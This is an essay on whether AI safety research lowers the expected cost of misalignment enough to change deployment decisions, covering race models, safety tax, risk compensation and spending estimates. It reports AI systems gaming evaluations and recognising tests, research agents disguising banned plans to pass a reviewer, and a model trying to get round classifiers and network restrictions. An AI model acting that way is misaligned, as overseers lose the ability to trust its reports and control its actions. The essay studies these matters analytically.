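# Does AI safety research lower the expected cost of misalignment enough to change deployment incentives?

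## The deployment decision and what safety research could change in it

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems less likely to be misaligned, and to limit the damage if they are. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and causes harm as a result. Much of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, so the people who learn how dangerous a system is often work for the people who decide when to release it. These companies compete with one another, as do the countries that host them. Economists have begun to study the release decision with tools first built for patent races and arms races, and their models make conflicting predictions about what developers do once their systems become safer.

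The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as putting a system into operational use, where people can reach it in real-world settings. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has few ways to do lasting harm, while a system with access to cloud computing infrastructure could create new computing resources or copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to another machine. A developer therefore chooses what to deploy, when, and with which permissions.

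Misalignment can start small. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched its training but failed outside it. The catastrophes in models of AI races are far more serious, up to people permanently losing control of AI systems, and experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. Researchers who build these models don't settle that dispute, but assume some chance of catastrophe and work out how it affects behaviour.

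### A choice under risk

A developer on the point of deploying faces a gamble. If the system is aligned, deployment earns a prize, V, which may be money, market position or strategic power. If the system is misaligned, the developer suffers damage, D. Write π for the chance that the system, if deployed now, does not cause the catastrophe. The expected cost of misalignment is then the chance of failure times the loss:

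(1 − π) × D

A system with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 has an expected cost of misalignment of 100. Research that halves the chance of failure lowers the expected cost to 50. Better containment that reduces the loss to 500 but leaves the chance at 10% lowers it by the same amount. These numbers, like those in the first table below, are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

Suppose for now that the developer has no rival and has already paid for the system. Deploying is then better than no deployment by anyone if πV is larger than (1 − π)D. The break-even threshold, which the value of the prize must exceed, is about 111 with a 10% chance of failure and about 53 with a 5% chance.

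| Prize if aligned | Expected gain at 10% risk | Expected gain at 5% risk | Expected cost of misalignment actually incurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −64, holds back | −12, holds back | 0 before, 0 after |
| 80 | −28, holds back | +26, deploys | 0 before, 50 after |
| 200 | +80, deploys | +140, deploys | 100 before, 50 after |

Because the decision to deploy has a threshold, the research in the table changes the developer's choice only when the prize is between 53 and 111, even though the research is equally good in every row. Whether research changes the decision therefore depends on how close the developer already was to the threshold, which depends on the prize and the damage as much as on the research.

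Nobody can measure π directly in a real system, though, so the developer acts on an estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how it will behave afterwards. They also report that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Research can change the developer's estimate without changing the system. A new test that uncovers a hidden fault makes the developer more worried, and one that makes the system look safer than it is makes the developer less worried, but neither changes how dangerous the system is.

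D is also awkward, because different parties suffer different losses. Suppose the developer bears only 100 of the total loss of 1,000 and others bear the rest. Its own expected cost is 10, so halving the chance of failure saves it 5 and saves everyone else 45. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to pay to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of checking what AI systems do. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result takes human time, which limits how cheap verification can become. As the gap widens, it becomes privately rational for a firm to deploy systems that nobody has verified, because the firm collects the gains while the risk is spread across others. A safety finding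 may therefore be worth little to the developer deciding whether to deploy, even if it is worth a great deal to the world.

### A rival who may deploy first

A developer with no rivals earns nothing and loses nothing by holding back. If it has a rival, holding back may let the rival deploy, keep most of the prize and expose both of them to the catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, therefore uses a preemption threshold as well as the break-even one. This is the value of the prize at which deploying first becomes better than letting the rival deploy first. The two thresholds may differ, and safety research may move them by different amounts.

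According to Bengio and colleagues, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, so heavy spending on risk reduction can put it at a disadvantage. Governments that see AI as economically and strategically important face a similar trade-off, especially if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Competition also affects how firms deploy, because limiting a system's permissions or keeping it out of critical settings takes time and money that a competitor may decline to spend. Bengio and colleagues say only that firms "may" face this disadvantage, and several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well those measures work over the long term.

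*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people behave under such pressure. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, while the experimenters varied the private cost of taking risks. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development. Volunteers in an idealised game are a weak guide to how a company's board would act, but the finding suggests that a developer's position in the race can affect its decisions, as well as the size of the danger.

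Racing means developing or deploying as fast as possible, while pacing means holding back so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm pick any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) counts anything slower than full speed as pacing, whether a lab moves computing power away from capability research or stops that research for a while. The term "pacing" entered public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace the frontier and other leaders of American AI firms voiced support. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

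When the choice is how fast to proceed, models use a hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time while capabilities are ahead of safety, because a single chance of failure at one moment doesn't capture this danger well. Small hazards add up over time. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month leads to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

Each of two rivals chooses based on what it expects the other to do, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the dilemma with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons lowers a side's payoff by 1, but a side that builds them first can take 2 from the other. If both build, the result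 is a standoff and each has lost 1 for nothing. The middle column of the table below gives these payoffs. The right-hand column adds an invented accident that makes both sides lose 2 whenever either builds.

| | Arms race (A's payoff, B's payoff) | With a shared loss of 2 if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −4 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

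In the plain arms race, A does better by building whatever B does. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B abstains, and −1 instead of −2 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get −1, although both would get 0 if neither built. Promising to abstain doesn't solve this, because a side whose promise is believed still gains by breaking it.

The shared loss turns this into a coordination game, in which each side's best move is to match the other. If B abstains, A now prefers to abstain, since building alone would bring −1. If B builds, A still prefers to build, because building brings −3 and abstaining brings −4. Mutual restraint and a mutual arms race are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. It is therefore in each side's interest to keep a promise to abstain, provided that it trusts the other to do the same.

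People disagree about which of these games the AI race resembles. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AI that could substitute for human thought on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate, and can get stuck because neither can change course alone without losing out. When the perceived risks exceed the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misalignment to a race model could create conditions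 for cooperation. The first paper's result depends on the risks that governments perceive, and safety researchers are among the people who tell governments how large those risks are.

### Two questions about the same research

People who ask whether safety research "works" are often asking two questions at once. The first is whether research makes a given deployment less dangerous, with the developer, the system and the release date held fixed. The second is whether research changes who deploys, when they do it and what they release. Tan touches on the first in a footnote, which offers safety research as an answer to a growing D because a higher π lowers the expected loss from misalignment. The footnote doesn't address the second question, whether the rivals would then deploy sooner.

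The earlier table shows that the same research can lower or raise the expected cost of misalignment, depending on the size of the prize. With a prize of 200, the developer deploys with or without the research, which cuts the expected cost from 100 to 50. With a prize of 80, the developer would not deploy without the research, so the expected cost starts at zero. The research makes deployment worthwhile and raises the expected cost to 50, even though the deployed system is safer than the one held back. Deploying is a good choice for the developer, which gains 26 on average, but people who share the loss and get none of the prize might disagree.

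A developer may also use the safer method to release a more powerful system. If that system has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 2,000, the expected cost is back at 100. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Or the developer may learn from the research that six more months of work would reduce the chance of failure to 2%, and wait. The expected cost of the original system would then be 20. A calculation that held the deployment fixed would give a saving of 50 in all of these cases.

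The literature contains two opposing intuitions about the developer's response. According to one, a developer that fears the loss has a reason to wait, and two rivals that fear a shared loss have a reason to restrain each other. On this view, research that makes systems safer weakens those reasons by changing π, or the developer's estimate of it.

The other intuition is that developers will be more careful if research makes precautions less burdensome. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax", which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for the speed, money or performance a developer gives up by deploying an aligned system rather than an equivalent unaligned one. Suppose a precaution would save a developer 50 in expected cost but lose it 80 in sales. The developer skips it. If research cuts the lost sales to 30, the developer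 adopts the precaution, even though its attitude to risk has not changed. In the paper's model, the tax is a number that sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When that number is low, developers keep safety high even when they are closely matched, because cutting corners would gain them little. The number can be negative in markets where buyers think only safe products perform well, such as self-driving cars, but Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off is more likely.

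Much research changes both quantities, which makes the two intuitions hard to test against each other. For example, a new method might find dangerous faults in a week where the old one took three months. A developer that would have skipped the three-month test now has time to run the new one. Another developer, which had held its system back because it had no time for the old test and would not release the system untested, now tests it and releases it.

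## How safety research lowers the probability and the damage of failure

Safety researchers can lower the expected cost of misalignment by raising π, reducing D, cutting the safety tax or improving the developer's estimate of π. Laboratories now publish measurements for some of this work, which are good evidence that particular methods change particular behaviours but much weaker evidence about catastrophes.

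### Training out bad behaviour

The most direct way to raise π is to train a system to misbehave less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, chose ten alignment failures that already have public benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule). The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals).

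For each failure, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. The agent then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

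The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed. A model that goes from 60% to 80%, for example, has closed half of its gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so an agent could not score well by improving one and neglecting the others.

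For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial multi-turn conversations, these methods also reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

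The team also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to design methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result owes something to luck as the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

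A smaller trial came closer to commercial practice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model to a Petri score of 65% with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which received the full alignment training, scores 72%. However, the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65% score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

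### Limiting what a failure can do

The damage from a failure, D, depends on what a misaligned system can reach and how soon somebody stops it. Suppose a failure does 1,000 units of damage if nobody notices it and 50 if a monitor catches it early. A monitor that catches 80% of failures reduces the average damage to 240, so with a 10% chance of failure the expected cost falls from 100 to 24. These numbers are invented, and in practice the 80% would be the hardest to establish, because a misaligned system might act only where it expects the monitor to miss it. Researchers in the field of AI control therefore test monitoring schemes against AI systems that play the part of a misaligned one.

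Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026, describes what monitors caught during internal use. The model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Monitors found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single outputs) they checked. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Even so, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 1,000 detected attempts in ten million completions, and the monitors may have missed others.

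The network restrictions are a form of containment, which keeps a system away from things it could damage. Staged access limits who can use the system. For example, Anthropic released one large model in two forms. The general public can use Fable 5, which has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards. Anthropic designed these limits largely to prevent human misuse, but a developer can also use staged access against misalignment, by giving a new system to a few closely watched users before anyone else depends on it.

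Such measures help most with failures that people can notice and reverse. If a system copied its weights to a computer outside the developer's control, the developer could no longer monitor the copy.

### Making precautions cheaper

To limit the safety tax, Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. On three of the seven failures that the human researchers worked on, none of their ideas passed this check and scored above zero on safety. The agents found methods that did both on all seven.

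For these failures in small models, the loss in measured performance can therefore be slight. But the check could miss small losses, because a method failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay below the interval for the original. Chen and colleagues also warn that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in fees for running Opus 4.8, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid its human researchers. This lowers the cost of finding a method, which a developer pays once. If the method reduces performance, the developer can lose sales for as long as the product is on the market, so that loss may matter more when deciding whether to adopt the method.

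More precise safeguards can also reduce the tax. With Opus 5, Anthropic began letting users at every access level search source code for security flaws, which helps people defend their own software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. Anthropic can therefore serve customers it would have had to refuse under a cruder block. The change may also raise D a little, since some attackers work from source code too.

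### Finding out how large the risk is

Evaluations test how a system behaves, while interpretability researchers study the computations inside it. A single result can greatly change the developer's estimate of the risk.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a hidden fault that would cause a catastrophe. A test flags 80 of the faulty systems and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Before testing, the developer of any one system estimates a 10% risk. If the test flags the system, the estimate rises to 64%, because 80 of the 125 flagged systems are faulty. If the system passes, the estimate falls to 2.3%, because 20 of the 875 that pass are faulty. The test changes the developer's estimate without changing whether the system has the fault.

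The test reduces harm only if the developer acts on the result. If each catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, a developer who deploys regardless of the result still faces an expected cost of 100. A developer who holds back flagged systems faces an expected cost of 20, but will sometimes hold back a safe system. Research that raises the estimated risk can therefore be among the most useful, provided that its findings can still stop the deployment.

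The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how accurate the test is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose most faulty systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so the test flags only 20 of the 100. A system that passes would then have an 8.6% chance of being faulty, but a developer who trusts the test's old record would still put the chance at 2.3%.

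In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a finding by Anthropic's researchers that the model could often tell evaluations from deployment even when it did not say so. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. The experiment did not change the model that customers used, but it gave anyone who had relied on the ordinary tests a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the company that the effect was not yet distorting the results much. He expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

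Training can make the problem worse, because a model that learns to spot tests will score better on them. In runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

Automated research could also produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains critical errors. It sets aside sabotage by the AI agents and the case in which nobody finds a solution, where developers at least know that they have failed. Alignment research involves many loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, and people and agents may overlook the same mistakes. If they do, the developer's estimate of π rises although π does not change.

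Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by fixing the benchmarks in advance, but they still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. The team reported no methods from the cheating attempts. They add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

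### From test results to a risk rating

These results measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. Nobody knows how often such misbehaviour would lead to a disaster, so the results don't give a figure for the risk of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies for misalignment in deployment, and did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their agents also could not work on failures that have no benchmark, either because the failure is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

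Rare failures would be hard to measure even with perfect benchmarks. If a system passes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. All of these runs must resemble real use, and they don't if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

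Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". For Opus 4.8, released in May, it repeated its rating for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8* as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The card for Opus 5 again gives a rating of "very low".

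The company's estimate has therefore risen while the label stayed the same. It rose even though Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Both can be true because a model can behave better in tests while its abilities and access make a failure more serious. The company is mainly concerned with systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and hide what they do. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He thinks alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk will probably keep rising.

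In May, Anthropic (2026) also applied "low" to a broader category, saying that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations", after evaluations that covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment. The rating is conditional on those safeguards staying in place.

A phrase like "very low" is too vague to use in (1 − π) × D, because it might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. With a loss of 1,000, the expected cost would be 10 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. A developer might deploy only in the second case.

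### A learning curve for π

Because no one has measured how research changes π, economists assume a formula. Tan, whose race model the introduction mentioned, uses one of the simplest:

π = 1 − exp(−λτ)

Here τ is the time developers spend on safety research before deployment, λ is the rate at which they learn, and exp(−λτ) is the remaining chance of catastrophe. If λ is 0.2 a year, an invented value, each year of research removes about 18% of the remaining risk, so π is 0.63 after 5 years and 0.86 after 10. The first year raises π by 18 percentage points and the tenth by only 3. With D at 1,000, the expected cost of misalignment is 368 after 5 years and 135 after 10.

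The formula rests on three strong assumptions. It starts at zero, so a system deployed without any safety research is certain to fail. It approaches 1, so enough research makes any system safe. It also makes learning depend only on time, but researchers might spend years on an approach with an unnoticed error, or automated agents might test in two days what used to take months.

The formula also assumes that progress in capabilities does not change the problem that safety research has to solve. Chen and colleagues doubt this. Harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each safety experiment slow, while researchers who improve capabilities get feedback more easily. If progress in capabilities makes a tenth of the accumulated safety knowledge obsolete every year, λτ in Tan's formula becomes 10λ × (1 − exp(−0.1τ)). With λ still at 0.2, π is 0.54 after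 5 years and 0.72 after 10, and it levels off at about 0.86.

In a footnote, Tan lets λ rise with a developer's spending on safety research, with each extra unit of spending raising it by less. The table uses an invented rule of this kind, in which λ is 0.2 times the square root of spending.

| Spending per year | λ | π after 5 years | Years until π reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 23 |
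| 4 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 5.8 |

Under this rule, a developer can spend more to reach a given level of safety sooner, but each year saved costs more than the last. Each fourfold increase in annual spending halves the wait and doubles the total bill. Developers who spend different amounts will also have different values of π on the same date.

### How much research is worth paying for

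The economist Charles Jones worked out how much a society should be willing to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that AI will be developed. In his model people give up some consumption for a period, ten years in the main case, and then face a single risk of extinction. Written with π, his formula for that risk is:

1 − π = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−αx)]

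δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is spending and α is how effective the spending is. The curve has the same shape as Tan's, with money in place of time. But it starts from a small risk instead of certain disaster, and some of the risk stays however much people spend.

In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending can remove. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. He values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy and about 180 times average annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The total, about 1.6 years' GDP, eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the overall risk from 1% to 0.67%.

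Such a large bill for such a modest reduction makes sense only because the model values lives so highly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The answer also depends on how well the spending works:

| Assumption changed from the main case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
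| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |

The best level of spending on safety research is lower than in the main case if the research works less well, because the money buys too little reduction in risk. It is also lower if the research works much better, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

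Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and the spending ineffective. For example, the best level is zero if the initial risk is 0.1% and everything else is as in the main case.

The effectiveness of safety research is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones lets the removable share of the risk take any value from 0 to 1, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues can't narrow that range because they measured behaviour on benchmarks. But the case for spending more doesn't rest on Jones's model alone. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher government spending against catastrophes, even without considering the interests of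 distant generations.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum spending at 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He gave no figure for current spending. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, $310 billion would employ about a million full-time researchers. Nobody has measured what an extra dollar of safety research would achieve at that scale.

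Jones's model leaves out whether research changes the decision to deploy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes that decision through a benevolent planner who can refuse to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. The economy grows by 1.75% a year without such AI and much faster with it, but a misaligned system might kill everyone at once.

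Suppose AI would raise growth to 10% a year and the planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year. If extra consumption can raise welfare without limit, the planner accepts a risk of extinction of up to about 40%. If the benefits of consumption level off, which Growiec and Prettner consider closer to most people's attitudes to risk, the planner accepts a risk of only about 6 in a million. On Tan's curve with λ at 0.2, research would lower the risk to 40% in less than five years but would need about 60 years to lower it to 6 in a million, so it could change the planner's decision decades sooner in the first case than in the second.

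Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. Tan points out a paradox in their work, which is that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in reducing that risk. A yearly chance of extinction works like a higher discount rate, because people who may not be alive in thirty years have less reason to pay for benefits that arrive then.

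Growiec and Prettner also calculated what share of consumption a planner would give up to prevent an extinction otherwise certain to come in 100 years. If AI drives growth of 5% a year and welfare can rise without limit, a planner with a discount rate of 1% would give up more than 99.9%, while more impatient planners with rates of 3% and 5% would give up 58% and 11%. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the same three planners would give up 79%, 71% and 69%. Impatience therefore weakens support for research on distant dangers much more than support for research on a system about to be deployed.

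## When a safer system leads a developer to take more risk

So far the developer has only chosen whether to deploy a finished system. But it may also respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful system, releasing it more widely or giving it more permissions. This is called risk compensation. Even a developer with no rivals may do it if fear of a catastrophe was holding it back.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the logic for a single AI developer. Suppose a system has a 61% chance of not causing a catastrophe, and research would raise this to 78% if the developer changed nothing else. The developer then makes the system more capable, which lowers the chance again. If it falls to 70%, the added capability has offset part of the safety gain. If it falls to 61%, the offset is full. If it falls to 47%, the offset is more than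 full, and the research has made a catastrophe more likely. These percentages and the other numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

The essay distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work because outsiders have already done some. Crowding out can also cancel a safety gain, but it isn't in the model, where outsiders do all the safety research and the developer decides only how far to push capability.

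### Choosing how much capability to deploy

Write C for the capability of the deployed system, which also covers how widely the developer deploys it. The model measures C by the prize it would bring, so V = C if the system is aligned. The chance of survival falls as C rises:

π = exp(−C/q)

Safety research raises q. At a capability level C of 10, raising q from 20 to 40 increases π, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, from 61% to 78%. C = 0 represents the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe at any q.

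Suppose first that the developer counts only the prize. One more unit of capability adds one unit to the prize, which the developer collects with probability π. The extra unit also lowers π by a fraction 1/q, which puts the existing prize, C, at greater risk. These effects balance when C = q. The chance of survival, π, is then exp(−1), or about 37%, whatever q is. If researchers double q, the developer doubles C, which fully offsets the safety gain and leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 63%.

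Now suppose the developer also fears a loss, D. Its expected gain, compared with no deployment, is

πC − (1 − π)D = exp(−C/q) × (C + D) − D

An extra unit of capability now endangers the prize and also exposes the developer to the loss, so the amount at stake is C + D. The best choice is where C + D = q, which gives

C = q − D

If q is below D, even a little capability is too dangerous, so the developer chooses C = 0. In the table, the developer's loss is 10. Society receives the same prize, but its total loss is 50, including the developer's 10.

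| q | C chosen | Survival (π) | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 2.1 | −13.6 |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 8.9 | −12.2 |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 23.3 | 0.0 |

At q = 10, the developer takes no risk. Doubling q makes a risky system worth deploying, and survival falls to 61%. Doubling q again would raise survival to 78% if the developer kept the same system, but the developer triples C instead, and survival falls to 47%. The expected cost of misalignment to society, (1 − π) × 50, rises from 0 to about 20 and then to 26.

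The developer gains at each step, since it could always have left C where it was. If it bore the whole loss of 50, society would gain whenever the developer did, because both would weigh the same prize against the same loss. It would then deploy nothing risky until q passed 50. In the table, it starts at 10, because other people bear four-fifths of the loss. Society does worst when q is about 26. It breaks even again only near 80, where the larger prize offsets a 58% chance of catastrophe, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction.

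### Why a cautious developer responds more

A developer with something to lose compensates more for added safety than one that counts only the prize. When q doubles, each extra unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, so the developer lets the total at stake, C + D, double as well. When q goes from 20 to 40, so does that total. D stays at 10, so C has to supply the whole increase and triples from 10 to 30.

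The cautious developer is safer at every q, with survival of 61% and 47%, compared with 37% for the other. Its caution matters less as q grows because the fixed loss of 10 becomes small relative to the prize. The essay identifies one kind of developer for which survival rises with q in this model, one that regards life without AI as worse than the catastrophe and so has a negative D. With D at −10, doubling q from 20 to 40 raises survival from 22% to 29%, a partial offset from a very low starting point. The essay considers a positive D more typical.

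These results depend on how research changes the survival curve. With the exponential curve, doubling q lets the developer have twice the capability at the same level of risk, so research works like a cut in the price of capability. The essay compares this to a government paying for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper and may lead a shopper to buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, the developer may choose more capability and a lower chance of survival.

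The exact curve matters less than the fact that safety work reduces the extra risk from each increase in capability. In a reply to a reader, the author tries π = 1 − C²/q, which makes weak systems nearly safe. A developer that considers only the prize then chooses a survival rate of two-thirds, again regardless of q. With D at 10, raising q from 100 to 400 lowers survival from 89% to 81%. The developer's added risk-taking still more than cancels the safety gain, but survival falls less sharply than under the earlier curve.

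Research has a different effect if it makes modest systems safer but not powerful ones. Suppose the developer can choose only between a system with C = 10 and one with C = 30, and D is again 10.

| | Modest system: survival, developer's gain | Powerful system: survival, developer's gain | Developer deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 61%, 2.1 | 22%, −1.1 | Modest |
| Research makes both safer | 78%, 5.6 | 47%, 8.9 | Powerful |
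| Research makes only the modest one safer | 78%, 5.6 | 22%, −1.1 | Modest |

In the last row, survival rises from 61% to 78%, with no offset. The essay's author therefore suggests, other things equal, working on the system a developer was going to deploy anyway. This is in tension with how researchers usually judge a safety method. Chen and colleagues counted it as a success when their training methods kept working on larger models, which for most purposes it is. But a method that works on a larger model also gives the developer a reason to release that model. The author adds that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For instance, if fewer people are working on them, new research is less likely to displace work that someone else would have done.

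Research that limits damage also affects the developer's choice, because C = q − D. Suppose q is 20 and better containment halves D from 10 to 5. The developer raises C from 10 to 15, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. The expected cost of misalignment still falls, from 3.9 to 2.6, because each failure does half as much harm. It would have fallen to 2.0 if the developer had kept C at 10, so the added risk offsets part of the reduction. But if D had started at 20, the developer would have deployed nothing risky, and containment that cut D to 10 would have raised the expected cost from 0 to 3.9.

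### When more risk buys little

The model so far lets the prize grow without limit. In practice, a developer would gain nothing from capability beyond some level, even if safety were no concern, because customers don't need more or because the system costs too much to build and run. Suppose that level is 30. The developer in the first table reaches it at q = 40 and stops there. Capability then no longer rises to offset further research, so survival climbs from 47% at q = 40 to 69% at q = 80 and 83% at q = 160. Survival doesn't return to its q = 20 level of 61% until research brings q to 60.

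Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. According to the essay, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough for many crashes to happen. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset that gain by taking more risk, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money.

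Heroin use is the author's example of an activity far below its limit. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away. If chemists made it exactly as safe as alcohol, many more people would probably use it, and it might eventually kill more people than alcohol does.

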